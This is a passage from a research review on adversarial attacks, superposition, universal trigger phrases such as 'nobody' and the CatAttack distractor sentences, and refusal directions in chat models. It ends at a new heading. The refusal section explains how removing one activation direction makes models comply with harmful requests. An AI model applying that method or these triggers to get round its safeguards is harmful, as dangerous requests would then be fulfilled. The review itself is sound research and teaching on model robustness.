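Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, which they revised for ICML in 2026 as *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their classifier receives one group of numbers per class and must name the group with the largest sum. A linear encoder compresses the numbers into $m$ dimensions, and a linear decoder turns the result into one score per class. A perturbation counts as adversarial only if it changes the classifier's answer without changing which group has the largest sum, so the correct label is never in doubt.

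Let $W_e$ be the encoder's matrix and $w_j$ the decoder's weights for class $j$. A perturbation $\delta$ raises the score of class $k$ relative to class $j$ by $(w_k - w_j)\cdot W_e\delta$. Among perturbations of a given length, the most effective one therefore satisfies

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

In the trained networks, the inputs for each class $c$ entered the narrow layer roughly along $w_c$. The best attack therefore changes those inputs in proportion to $w_c\cdot(w_k-w_j)$, even when $c$ is neither the original class nor the target. The overlaps between class directions predict these changes, which look arbitrary from the inputs alone. The formula does not include the original input, so each pair of classes has one best attack direction.

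The researchers compared this formula with perturbations found by a standard attack that repeatedly takes small steps up the slope of the loss. The cosine similarity (the inner product after scaling both vectors to length 1) was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random perturbations scored about 0. Adding a ReLU and biases to the decoder made almost no difference. Perturbations from two attacks that don't use slopes matched the formula less closely, scoring 0.79 and 0.55 with 90 classes.

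This agreement is weaker evidence for superposition than it seems. In a linear classifier, the attack follows a slope that points almost exactly in the formula's direction, whether or not any features overlap. An independent replication, which got similarities of 1.00, found that attacks on networks without superposition also matched the formula but failed to change the answer. It also showed that 0 is too low a baseline, since random perturbations that happened to succeed had a similarity of 0.64 with the formula for six classes and 0.21 for 90.

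Varying how tightly features are packed gives better evidence. The table shows the percentage of answers that stayed correct under attack in networks with two or five dimensions. All attacks had the same size limit.

| Classes per dimension | Stevinson and colleagues, 2 dimensions | Replication, 2 dimensions | Stevinson and colleagues, 5 dimensions | Replication, 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
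| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Both sets of results show the same steep decline. The replication used longer training and a more thorough attack, which probably explains most of the differences between them. The number of classes can't be the main cause of the decline, although each step down a column adds classes, which makes it more likely that two sums are nearly tied. Ten classes in five dimensions were far more robust than eight classes in two dimensions (87.2 against 11.1 percent in the original, and 70.5 against 18.7 percent in the replication).

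Every best attack on this classifier is $W_e^\top$ times a vector in $m$ dimensions, so with 90 classes and a 30-dimensional layer, all the attack directions lie in a 30-dimensional subspace of input space. This would be true even if the layer held only 30 perpendicular features, so the small subspace of normals in CaffeNet is not, by itself, evidence of superposition.

Overlap determines which perturbations work within the subspace. Stevinson and colleagues give an example with three class directions in a plane, where the first two are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and the third is either $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ or $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$. Both arrangements span the same plane, but an attack from the first class to the second has no effect on the third class's inputs in one arrangement and changes them strongly in the other.

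A network can be vulnerable to attack even without superposition. The first version of the paper includes a network trained to add two numbers and report the remainder after division. It represented its features as waves along perpendicular directions, without superposition, but attacks still fooled it by distorting those waves. A perturbation that the researchers built by hand from the network's frequencies succeeded at a length of 0.22, close to the 0.17 that the standard attack needed.

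### When crowding produces the same overlaps twice

If attacks follow the overlaps between features, they should transfer between networks with similar overlaps. Stevinson and colleagues proved a simple case. If the internal directions of two networks differ only by a rotation, every overlap is the same, and so are the best input perturbations. (The negative result of Gupta and colleagues for such networks concerned attacks on activations, not on inputs.)

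Separately trained networks have similar overlaps only if something pushes them toward the same arrangement. The researchers varied how often features occurred together in the training data. In the paper's first version, with seven classes in two dimensions, the correlation between different networks' arrangements was 0.23 when features were independent, 0.47 when they occurred in pairs, and 0.88 when each class tended to occur with its neighbours in a ring. The transfer rate rose from 18 to 32 to 94 percent across the same three conditions.

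Olah and colleagues found something similar for independent features, in what they describe as a very preliminary note. They trained two toy models that differed only in their random seed. The useful weights were similar in both models, but the interference weights were not. Crowding alone therefore doesn't seem to make interference recur across networks. When interference does recur, correlations in the data are the likely reason.

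How correlations between features shape their arrangement is less clear. In the first version of their paper, Stevinson and colleagues proposed that networks arrange features that often occur together to minimize interference between them. The replication found the same link between similar arrangements and transfer, but it also found that such features can do the opposite. When dimensions were scarce, paired features tilted toward each other and eventually merged onto a shared axis.

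The agreement can also disappear in better classifiers. Image networks trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged their classes similarly from run to run, with easily confused classes close together. Stevinson and colleagues then fine-tuned a network pretrained on millions of ImageNet pictures. It classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and its class directions were about evenly spaced, in an order that changed from run to run. If shared class arrangements were the main cause of transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between networks like these.

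### A vision transformer with an adjustable bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition in a vision transformer by adding a narrow layer just before its ten CIFAR-10 scores. They trained versions in which this layer had two, three, five or ten dimensions, so only the widest had room for ten perpendicular class directions. They then attacked each network with perturbations tailored to each image, under an L∞ limit of 2 on the 0 to 255 scale.

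To test whether the attacks exploited overlaps, they profiled each attack by its relation to the classes other than the original and the target. They did this in both the narrow layer and input space, then correlated the two profiles. They also tested the networks on ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and weather effects.

| Dimensions in the bottleneck | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Accuracy, attacked | Correlation of attack profiles |
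|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 0.16 |

The correlations support part of the account. In a crowded bottleneck, attacks are related to the other classes as expected from the overlaps, and this pattern fades as the bottleneck widens. The correlation also fell in a ResNet-50, from 0.80 to 0.33, while accuracy stayed between 94 and 98 percent, so low accuracy in the narrow networks can't explain the pattern.

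Accuracy under attack is harder to reconcile with superposition as the cause of vulnerability. Giving each class its own dimension removed nearly all the vulnerability in the toy classifier but had little effect in the transformer. As a share of clean accuracy, the transformer's accuracy under attack even fell, from about 20 percent with two dimensions to 15 percent with ten. Stevinson and colleagues note that accuracy on corrupted images rises with the bottleneck's width while accuracy under attack does not, and conclude that a lack of capacity does not fully explain the vulnerability. That conclusion is reasonable, but the same results also indicate that superposition in this layer is not what makes the network vulnerable, and that it affects the form of the attacks far more than their success.

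The cause might be superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment does not control. Each of those layers has 384 dimensions and could represent many more features than that. In the paper's first version, the researchers attached the bottleneck to an already trained transformer and kept the rest fixed. Narrower bottlenecks did reduce robustness relative to clean accuracy in that setup, so the effect evidently depends on how the network learns to use the narrow layer.

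### Changing robustness to see whether superposition follows

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. If so, changing either superposition or robustness should change the other. Gorton and Lewis tested this with toy models that store 100 features in 20 dimensions.

They measured superposition with a quantity from Elhage and colleagues, the number of features per dimension. A stored feature's direction has a length of about 1 and a dropped one has a length of about 0, so the sum of the squared lengths roughly counts the stored features, and dividing by $m$ gives the number per dimension. (Gorton and Lewis print a formula that divides by the number of features instead, which must be a slip, since the result could hardly exceed 1.)

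To test whether superposition affects vulnerability, Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models on data in which each feature was active between 10 and 100 percent of the time. Sparser data led to more superposition, and models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. With the attack that Elhage and colleagues had used, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. The main weakness of this test is that it changes the data along with the superposition. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should by themselves make attacks harder, because more ReLUs are off, so the true effect of superposition may be larger than the test shows.

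They also tested the other direction and found that adversarial training, with half of the loss coming from attacked inputs, reduced the number of features per dimension. In one pair of models they examined closely, the overlaps between features were on average twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried adversarial training in 2022, and needed attack vectors 80 percent as long as the input vectors to eliminate superposition completely.

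The number of features per dimension does not fully determine vulnerability even in these models. Adversarially trained models were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted. Vulnerability was also lower where features formed pairs that point in opposite directions. An attacker gains little from such a pair because each feature overlaps with only one other, and the ReLU removes the negative effect of that overlap. The hundred-feature attack needs many features that overlap with the same target, and the average number of features per dimension does not measure how overlaps are distributed.

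In a real image classifier, ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, Gorton and Lewis could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in such a network. They took existing versions with different amounts of adversarial training and fitted a sparse autoencoder to the activations of each. With the same limit on how many features could be active at once, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, because activations are harder for an autoencoder to reconstruct when many features overlap.

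There is another plausible explanation, though they could think of none. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training can make a network ignore whole groups of input directions. The network's activations may then vary in fewer ways, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the remaining features overlap as much as before.

Gorton and Lewis also counted the active autoencoder features in the last stage of a ResNet-18. Clean images activated 126 on average, and images changed by a strong attack activated 351, as expected if attacks push many interfering features at once. A weaker, single-step attack activated only 128. The autoencoder was trained on ordinary images, so some of the extra features may reflect its poor fit to unusual activations.

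### Overlaps that recur in language models

Interference might also help explain why unrelated text can influence a chat model. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues, 2025) looked for pairs of features with unrelated meanings but overlapping directions in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. The researchers obtained the features from sparse autoencoders, had another language model describe each one, and compared the descriptions to judge whether the meanings were related.

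They then added one feature's direction to a model's activations and measured whether the model became more likely to predict words associated with the other feature. As the account predicts, it did, and the effect was larger for pairs with larger overlaps, even after adjusting for similarity of meaning. The researchers chose the strength of the added vector separately for each sentence and kept the best result, so the test does not show that one fixed vector works on every input.

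A second method computed a different vector from the model's gradients on the text that most activates a feature. Its effects were about ten times as large, but they hardly depended on how much the features overlapped. Vectors made from the target feature's own text even worked less well than those made from the text of interfering features. Most of this method's effect must therefore come from something other than the overlaps that the autoencoders measured.

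Gong and colleagues next tested whether overlaps found in both small models could be used to influence larger ones, two Llama 3.1 models and Gemma 2 9B. They put short texts associated with an interfering feature before a prompt and counted how often words of the target type entered the model's top 30 predictions. For scientific words in the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, the rate was 42.2 percent with random text, 48.2 percent with text for a strongly interfering feature and 67.3 percent with text for the target feature itself.

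That was the largest effect among the three word types the researchers highlight. Across these three types and three larger models, strongly interfering text outperformed random text by 0.3 to 6.0 percentage points. Strongly interfering text also outperformed weakly interfering text in seven of nine comparisons, but in only two of six in the small models where the researchers measured the overlaps. For several other word types, the pattern did not clearly carry over to the larger models. The results suggest that some associations recur across models, but give little reason to think that the size of the overlap determines how well a text works.

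Some of the recurring overlaps may also be real associations rather than interference. Gong and colleagues had two language models judge 459,229 pairs with large overlaps and apparently unrelated meanings. At least one judge found a plausible indirect link in 27.7 percent of them. In a separate test, a judge compared pairs with large and small overlaps but equally similar descriptions, and chose the pair with the large overlap as more closely related 64.3 percent of the time. One pair links Beethoven with suffering, which the researchers suggest his deafness may explain. A model that uses such a link to predict text has learned something useful from its data, and more dimensions would not remove the link.

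### Universal patterns are a hard case for superposition

Nearly all of this evidence concerns perturbations tailored to each input. The toy classifier has one best attack for each pair of classes, so superposition can in principle produce shared directions. However, these experiments did not test a single perturbation across many images in a deep network. In the first version of their paper, Stevinson and colleagues cautioned that universal perturbations may be too constrained to activate the combinations of features that interference requires.

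The appearance of universal patterns is another reason for doubt. An attack through interference slightly changes many features, most of which are related to the target only because their directions overlap with it. Gorton and Lewis use this to explain why adversarial perturbations look like noise. That description fits tailored perturbations, but not the recognisable birds and mushrooms in the universal patterns of Park and colleagues. These patterns seem to activate the target's own features directly, although interference may still contribute through their less recognisable parts. A universal pattern also has to work on thousands of photographs, which probably favours strong, direct evidence for the target over a fragile sum of small overlaps.

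## Trigger phrases in text and the shortcuts behind them

An image pattern can be faint because colour values can change by small amounts, but a language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, with no intermediate values between them. A universal perturbation for text is therefore usually a short phrase added to every input, and its size is measured in words. Anyone can see the phrase, so it counts as an adversarial perturbation only if it leaves the correct answer unchanged. A small norm more or less guarantees this for images, but for text someone has to judge whether the correct answer is still the same, and that judgement is sometimes debatable.

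Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, called such phrases triggers and found them for several kinds of language model. They traced many of them to quirks of the training data, so their paper makes the clearest case that the data explains universal perturbations.

### Choosing words with gradients

A language model first turns each token into a vector called its embedding. An attacker can calculate the gradient $g$ of the loss with respect to the embedding of a trigger word. Here the loss is low when the model gives the label the attacker wants. Replacing the current word's embedding $e$ with another word's embedding $e'$ should change the loss by about

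$$(e'-e)\cdot g .$$

Suppose the current word is at $(0.2, 0.1)$ and the gradient is $(1, -2)$. A candidate at $(-0.3, 0.4)$ should change the loss by −1.1 and one at $(0.6, 0.2)$ by +0.2, so the first is better. This straight-line estimate is rough because words are far apart, so the search runs the most promising candidates through the model and keeps the one that works best. It starts from a filler such as "the the the" and improves one position at a time.

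This search averages the gradient over a batch of inputs, so, like the search for image patterns, it can succeed only if the gradients for different inputs partly agree.

Wallace and colleagues first attacked a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, and they excluded opinion words from their search for trigger phrases. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 percent. Putting "comedy comedy blutarsky" in front of negative reviews cut accuracy on those from 86.6 to 23.6 percent. Longer triggers worked better. On positive reviews, a one-word trigger reduced accuracy to 46 percent, and a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13 percent.

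A one-word trigger was enough in natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (neutral). The researchers put one word in front of each hypothesis in SNLI, a standard dataset for this task. They searched for trigger words with two models of different design, ESIM and DA, and held back a third, a version of DA with different embeddings. The table gives accuracy in percent.

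| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | Held-back model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | none | 89.5 | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| Entailment | nobody | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Entailment | championship | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Neutral | none | 84.6 | 79.7 | 83.0 |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.5 | 8.5 | 13.6 |
| Contradiction | none | 86.3 | 84.8 | 85.2 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3 | 70.9 | 60.7 |

With "nobody" in front, DA classified 99.4 percent of the entailed hypotheses as contradictions.

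### Words that give the label away

For each premise in SNLI, paid workers had to write one hypothesis per label, and they fell into habits that left clues to the labels. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) shows that a simple classifier can label many hypotheses correctly without the premise, and does much better than always guessing the most common label.

Wallace and colleagues measured how strongly each word goes with each label using pointwise mutual information,

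$$\mathrm{PMI}(\text{word},\text{label}) = \log\frac{p(\text{word},\text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})} .$$

A word's PMI with a label is 0 if the word occurs equally often with every label. If the three labels are equally common and 80 percent of a word's uses are in contradictions, its PMI with that label is $\log 2.4$, or about 0.88. The researchers added 100 to the counts so that rare words could not score highly by chance. "Nobody" had the highest PMI with contradiction of any word in the dataset. Of the 30 trigger words the researchers list, 23 had a PMI above the 95th percentile for the label they pushed predictions toward.

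That is only a correlation, so they also took words with high PMI for contradiction and used them as triggers without any search. "No", "tv" and "naked" lowered DA's accuracy on entailed hypotheses to 2.3, 1.5 and 3.8 percent. An attacker could have found these words by counting, without access to a model.

The exceptions are also consistent with models relying on shortcuts. Triggers rarely made a model answer "entailment", and only five of the ten words aimed at that label were above the 95th percentile. Wallace and colleagues suspect that models recognise entailment mostly by how many words the two sentences share, which a fixed trigger cannot increase for every pair.

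Some of the apparent errors may be correct answers, however, because the trigger changes the hypothesis's meaning. "Sad" successfully changed predictions from entailment to neutral, but a premise about people on a loading dock doesn't imply that they are sad, so "neutral" is a reasonable answer. "Nobody" might similarly turn a hypothesis into a denial. This explanation can't account for "tv" or "championship".

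### When counting words is not enough

Word counts explain much less in question answering. SQuAD is a dataset of questions about paragraphs, and the model must pick out the words in the paragraph that answer each question. Wallace and colleagues added a trigger containing a false answer to each paragraph and counted how often the model chose exactly that answer. For "where" questions, the false answer was "new york". The table compares three versions of the trigger on BiDAF, the model they attacked. The middle version surrounds the false answer with words that often occur near real answers to that type of question, and is the best of twenty random selections of those words.

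| Question | False answer alone | With words common near answers | With words from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why | 0.6% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Who | 13.8% | 25.5% | 48.3% |
| When | 28.6% | 29.1% | 44.0% |
| Where | 16.9% | 19.9% | 46.7% |

The models seem to rely on a broader shortcut of looking for an answer of the right type, such as a date or a place. When the researchers reduced every question to its question word, the triggers succeeded 96 percent of the time for "why" and 100 percent for the other three. The shortcut probably works in training because many paragraphs contain only one date or one place that could be the answer.

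These triggers also transferred less well than the SNLI words. The "where" trigger worked on 46.7 percent of questions for BiDAF but on fewer than 10 percent for each of three other models. A version made on two copies of BiDAF reached 30.7 percent on one of those models. Removing some of its words, which left "new york" surrounded by repetitions of "where", raised that to 51.3 percent. The remaining words, which a person can understand, carried over to the other model, while the removed words had been fitted to BiDAF.

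### Shared data or shared geometry

Networks trained on SNLI can all learn that "nobody" is evidence of contradiction, which would explain why the word works as a trigger on most hypotheses and across several models.

Rebalancing SNLI so that "nobody" occurs equally often with each label, then retraining DA, would test whether the data or the model's design is responsible for the trigger. If the data are responsible, "nobody" should stop working as a trigger, and retraining on data where it occurs mostly in entailed hypotheses should make it a trigger for entailment. If the design is responsible, the old trigger should still work, or equally strong new ones should appear. A second experiment could keep the data and change the design. If the data are responsible, the same triggers should work on the new model.

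Wallace and colleagues did a small-scale version of the converse experiment, and their SNLI results matched what the data explanation predicts. But all their models for a given task were trained on the same dataset, and they left cross-dataset triggers to future work. No one seems to have published the full experiment for triggers since.

Related evidence suggests that the shortcuts themselves vary with the data. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a survey of ten inference datasets in which classifiers that saw only the hypothesis beat the most-common-label baseline on six. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), researchers trained the same kinds of classifier on hypotheses written by people and by language models. Those trained on one language model's sentences did much better on other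 language models' sentences than on SNLI, so the shortcut depended on who wrote the data. For images, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues came closer to the full test by swapping the frequencies in every training photograph, and the networks' sensitive directions moved accordingly.

Even the full experiment would show only where the weakness comes from. It would not settle the mechanistic claim that the network represents the weakness along one activation direction. Wallace and colleagues did not intervene on activations.

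### Cats, savings and wrong answers

The models of 2019 had each learned one task from one dataset. Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, learn from far more varied text, but irrelevant sentences can still mislead them. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes CatAttack, a method for finding sentences that mislead these models across mathematics problems.

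They used GPT-4o to propose additions to a problem, up to twenty times, until a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, got it wrong. This worked for 574 of the 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 had solved. Of those 574 altered problems, 114 also produced wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model. When people checked these, only about 60 percent still had the same meaning as the original problem. From the rest of the search the researchers kept three additions that suit any problem:

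- "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments."
- "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives."
- "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

On 225 new problems, R1's error rate rose from 1.5 to 4.5 percent. For a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, it rose from about 2.8 to 8 percent.

This tripling is weaker evidence than it looks. The higher figures count a problem as failed if any of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so the model had three chances to fail. If the baseline is the error rate for a single attempt, as it appears to be, and errors are independent, then three attempts with sentences that had no effect would still produce at least one error in $1-0.985^3 = 4.4$ percent of cases for R1 and 8.2 percent for the smaller model. Real errors cluster on hard problems, which would lower these figures, so the sentences probably do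 have some effect. On its own, the savings advice multiplied R1's errors by 1.7, and the question about 175 multiplied them by 2.0. Rajeev and colleagues write that the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of an error, but the multiplier they list for it is 1.0 for R1 and 1.24 for the smaller model.

The two stronger sentences can change a model's answer through their meaning. In one problem, a shop owner spends $25,000 to open and $1,500 a month, and recovers the opening cost in ten months. The correct monthly revenue is $4,000. With the savings advice added, DeepSeek V3 answered $4,625, which would be right if the owner set aside 20 percent of the profit (2,500 / 0.8 + 1,500). In another problem, R1 ran into a contradiction while trying to find the length of a triangle's side and settled on 175 because the problem included it as a suggested answer. The correct answer was 61.

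The sentences also made answers longer. R1's answers more than doubled in length in 16 percent of cases, and OpenAI's o1's did so in 10 percent. Rajeev and colleagues don't report how often this happens when a model answers the original problem twice.

### Do irrelevant sentences still mislead models?

There seems to be no published test of the three CatAttack sentences on the strongest models of 2026. The closest evidence comes from tests that add an irrelevant clause written to fit a particular problem. Such clauses are not universal perturbations, but they allow better controls. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of test with school mathematics problems and found that one irrelevant clause lowered accuracy by up to 65 percent.

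Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, compared three kinds of added clause: a neutral clause without numbers, a neutral clause with a number, and a clause that used the same number in a way that seemed relevant. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points when the models wrote out their working.

| Model | Neutral, no number | Neutral, with number | Misleading |
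|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 |

Extra text alone therefore does little harm. A remark about sleeping cats resembles the first kind of clause, which fits its weak effect on R1. One explanation is that models learn another shortcut from the data, using every number they see because nearly every number in a school problem matters. But a person might also assume that a number is there for a reason.

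*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests how much of the accuracy loss comes from clauses that really are ambiguous. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 clauses for the study, and these reproduced the large accuracy drops reported in 2024. GPT-5.5 then removed every clause that a reasonable solver might take into account, such as a remark that some of a player's three-point baskets later counted as two-pointers, leaving 117. With these, the accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

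The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the version tested was the one available when the original paper came out. In that paper, its accuracy dropped from 94.9 to 63.0 percent, so the difference came from better clauses rather than a better model. The method is somewhat circular, since a language model asked to discard ambiguous clauses may discard the ones that mislead language models. With 117 problems, the test could also miss an effect as small as CatAttack's.

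Weaker models still have trouble with irrelevant information. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points, and other models up to 41, when Bangla mathematics problems contained irrelevant details. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) report that average accuracy hides changes in individual predictions when the context contains irrelevant text. A fooling rate would count those changes.

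Qu and Gomes also looked for where in Llama misleading clauses take effect. They took problems that the model solved with a neutral clause but not with a misleading one, and copied the model's activations on the neutral version into its run on the misleading version. At layer 22 of 80, this fully restored the probability of the correct answer. By layer 36 it restored only about a tenth, so the model had apparently selected the wrong calculation by then.

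*Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that a small Qwen reasoning model attended far more to distracting text in the problems it got wrong. The distractors could be drawing attention away from the rest of the problem, or the model could be mistaking them for relevant information, which would also require attending to them. The evidence favours the second explanation, because the neutral clauses with numbers did much less harm than the misleading ones, even though they were just as long.

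Qu and Gomes identified 297 attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, that responded to the misleading clause in layers 23 to 36. Some pushed the model toward using the clause and others pushed against it. On ordinary problems that the model had solved, switching off all 297 heads reduced accuracy from 100 to 2 percent, while switching off as many random heads from other layers reduced it only to 98 percent. As with the image directions that Jetley and colleagues studied, the parts involved in the model's failures are also needed for its correct answers. Doubling the output of the heads that pushed against the clause corrected 51 percent of the failures, compared with 19 percent for random heads. Doubling the output of the heads that pushed toward it also corrected 33 percent, so the same heads probably do more than one job.

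## Refusal in chat models: one direction or several

The work on trigger phrases left open whether a few activation directions control a behaviour. Refusal allows a direct test. Developers train chat models to decline requests for help with crimes or weapons, and a model has to do this for thousands of requests that share no wording. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that one direction controls refusal in each of thirteen models. Later researchers have found many more directions that control it and disagree about whether these belong to one mechanism or several.

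### The residual stream and the difference in means

A transformer, the design behind most chat models, keeps one vector for each token and updates it by addition. The vector starts as the token's embedding. In each layer, attention adds its result first, and then the part that works on each token separately, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), adds its own. For the token at position $i$ in layer $l$,

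$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

This running sum is called the residual stream. Whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so all later layers can use it. A researcher who adds a vector to the stream therefore changes it in the same way a layer does.

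To find a direction for refusal, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \text{mean activation (harmful)} - \text{mean activation (harmless)} .$$

If the averages were (3, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 2), the difference would be (2, 0, 0). Averaging largely cancels the topic and wording of individual requests and keeps what differs systematically between the groups. But the groups differ in more than one way, because the harmful requests are about dangerous things and the model is also about to refuse them. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their "refusal direction" may represent harm or danger instead. The calculation gives a different vector for each layer and token position, and they kept the one that worked best on a separate set of requests.

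### Removing the direction and adding it

The thirteen models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. Normally they refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. When the researchers removed the component of every activation along $r$, refusal rates fell and the models produced unsafe answers. When the researchers instead added $r$ to the activations for 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse those. Gemma 7B, asked for three health benefits of yoga, replied that yoga could be dangerous. This suggests that $r$ represents harm as well as the decision to refuse.

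The added vector is the same for every request, so it is the activation-space counterpart of a universal perturbation. Both tests intervene on the activations, so they are much stronger evidence than a linear readout.

The removal test worked less well in some settings. The table shows how often models complied with 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, as judged by an automated classifier. A system prompt is a standing instruction that precedes the conversation.

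| Model | Unmodified, default system prompt | Direction removed, default system prompt | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The default system prompt for Llama 2 contains explicit safety guidelines. With that prompt in place, the 70B model complied with fewer than one request in twenty even with the direction removed, so something else must have been keeping it from complying. Arditi and colleagues think the prompt's content is only part of the reason, and that the two families may respond differently to system prompts in general.

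Removing the direction did little damage to other abilities. For the largest model in each family, scores on tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. That test covers conspiracies and stereotypes, topics close to those that models refuse to discuss.

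Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. They showed that one direction passes both tests, which leaves open how many others do.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. They adjusted a random vector step by step, rather than averaging activations, until it passed both tests and removing it barely changed the answers to harmless requests. The drop in TruthfulQA accuracy was about 40 percent smaller, on average, when they removed the resulting directions than when they removed the difference in means. Some of the earlier damage therefore came from removing things other than refusal that the difference in means had picked up.

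They then looked for whole regions of working directions. Starting from $N$ perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$, they required every combination

$$r = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,$$

to control refusal, apart from the one where every $\lambda_i$ is zero. Such a region is called a cone. With two vectors, it is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. Quality fell as dimensions were added, because more of the sampled directions worked poorly. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions. The larger Qwen models coped better with high-dimensional cones, perhaps because their activations have more room (5,120 numbers in the 14B model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

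Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. Removing one from an activation doesn't immediately change the component along the other, but later layers work from the altered activation and may then write less of the other direction. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this happen both ways between the difference in means and a working direction perpendicular to it. They therefore defined independence by effect. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are "representationally independent" if removing either one leaves the other equally present at every layer:

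$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\lambda}, \mu\big).$$

Even with a penalty for breaking this condition, the search found several directions whose removal undid refusal far more often than removing a random vector did. Each new direction was less effective than the one before. Removing several together worked better than removing one, and in Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction. Input text can also affect these directions, since an optimised suffix weakened one of them.

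Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several distinct mechanisms drive refusal. They note as a limitation that they optimised all the directions to produce the same target answers. A more basic problem is that a model with a single decision rule can produce all of these results. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and the model refuses when $x_1 + x_2$ is greater than 3. Harmful requests sit at (2, 2), with a score of 4, and harmless ones at (1, 1), with a score of 2. Setting either coordinate to zero lowers the harmful score to 2, so the model answers. Adding 2 to either coordinate raises the harmless score to 4, so the model refuses. Every direction between the two axes also passes both tests, so the whole quarter-plane is a cone. Changing one coordinate leaves the other unchanged, and removing both lowers the score further than removing one.

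The cones therefore show that refusal has several inputs that can be changed separately. They don't show that it has several decision mechanisms.

### Different reasons for refusing

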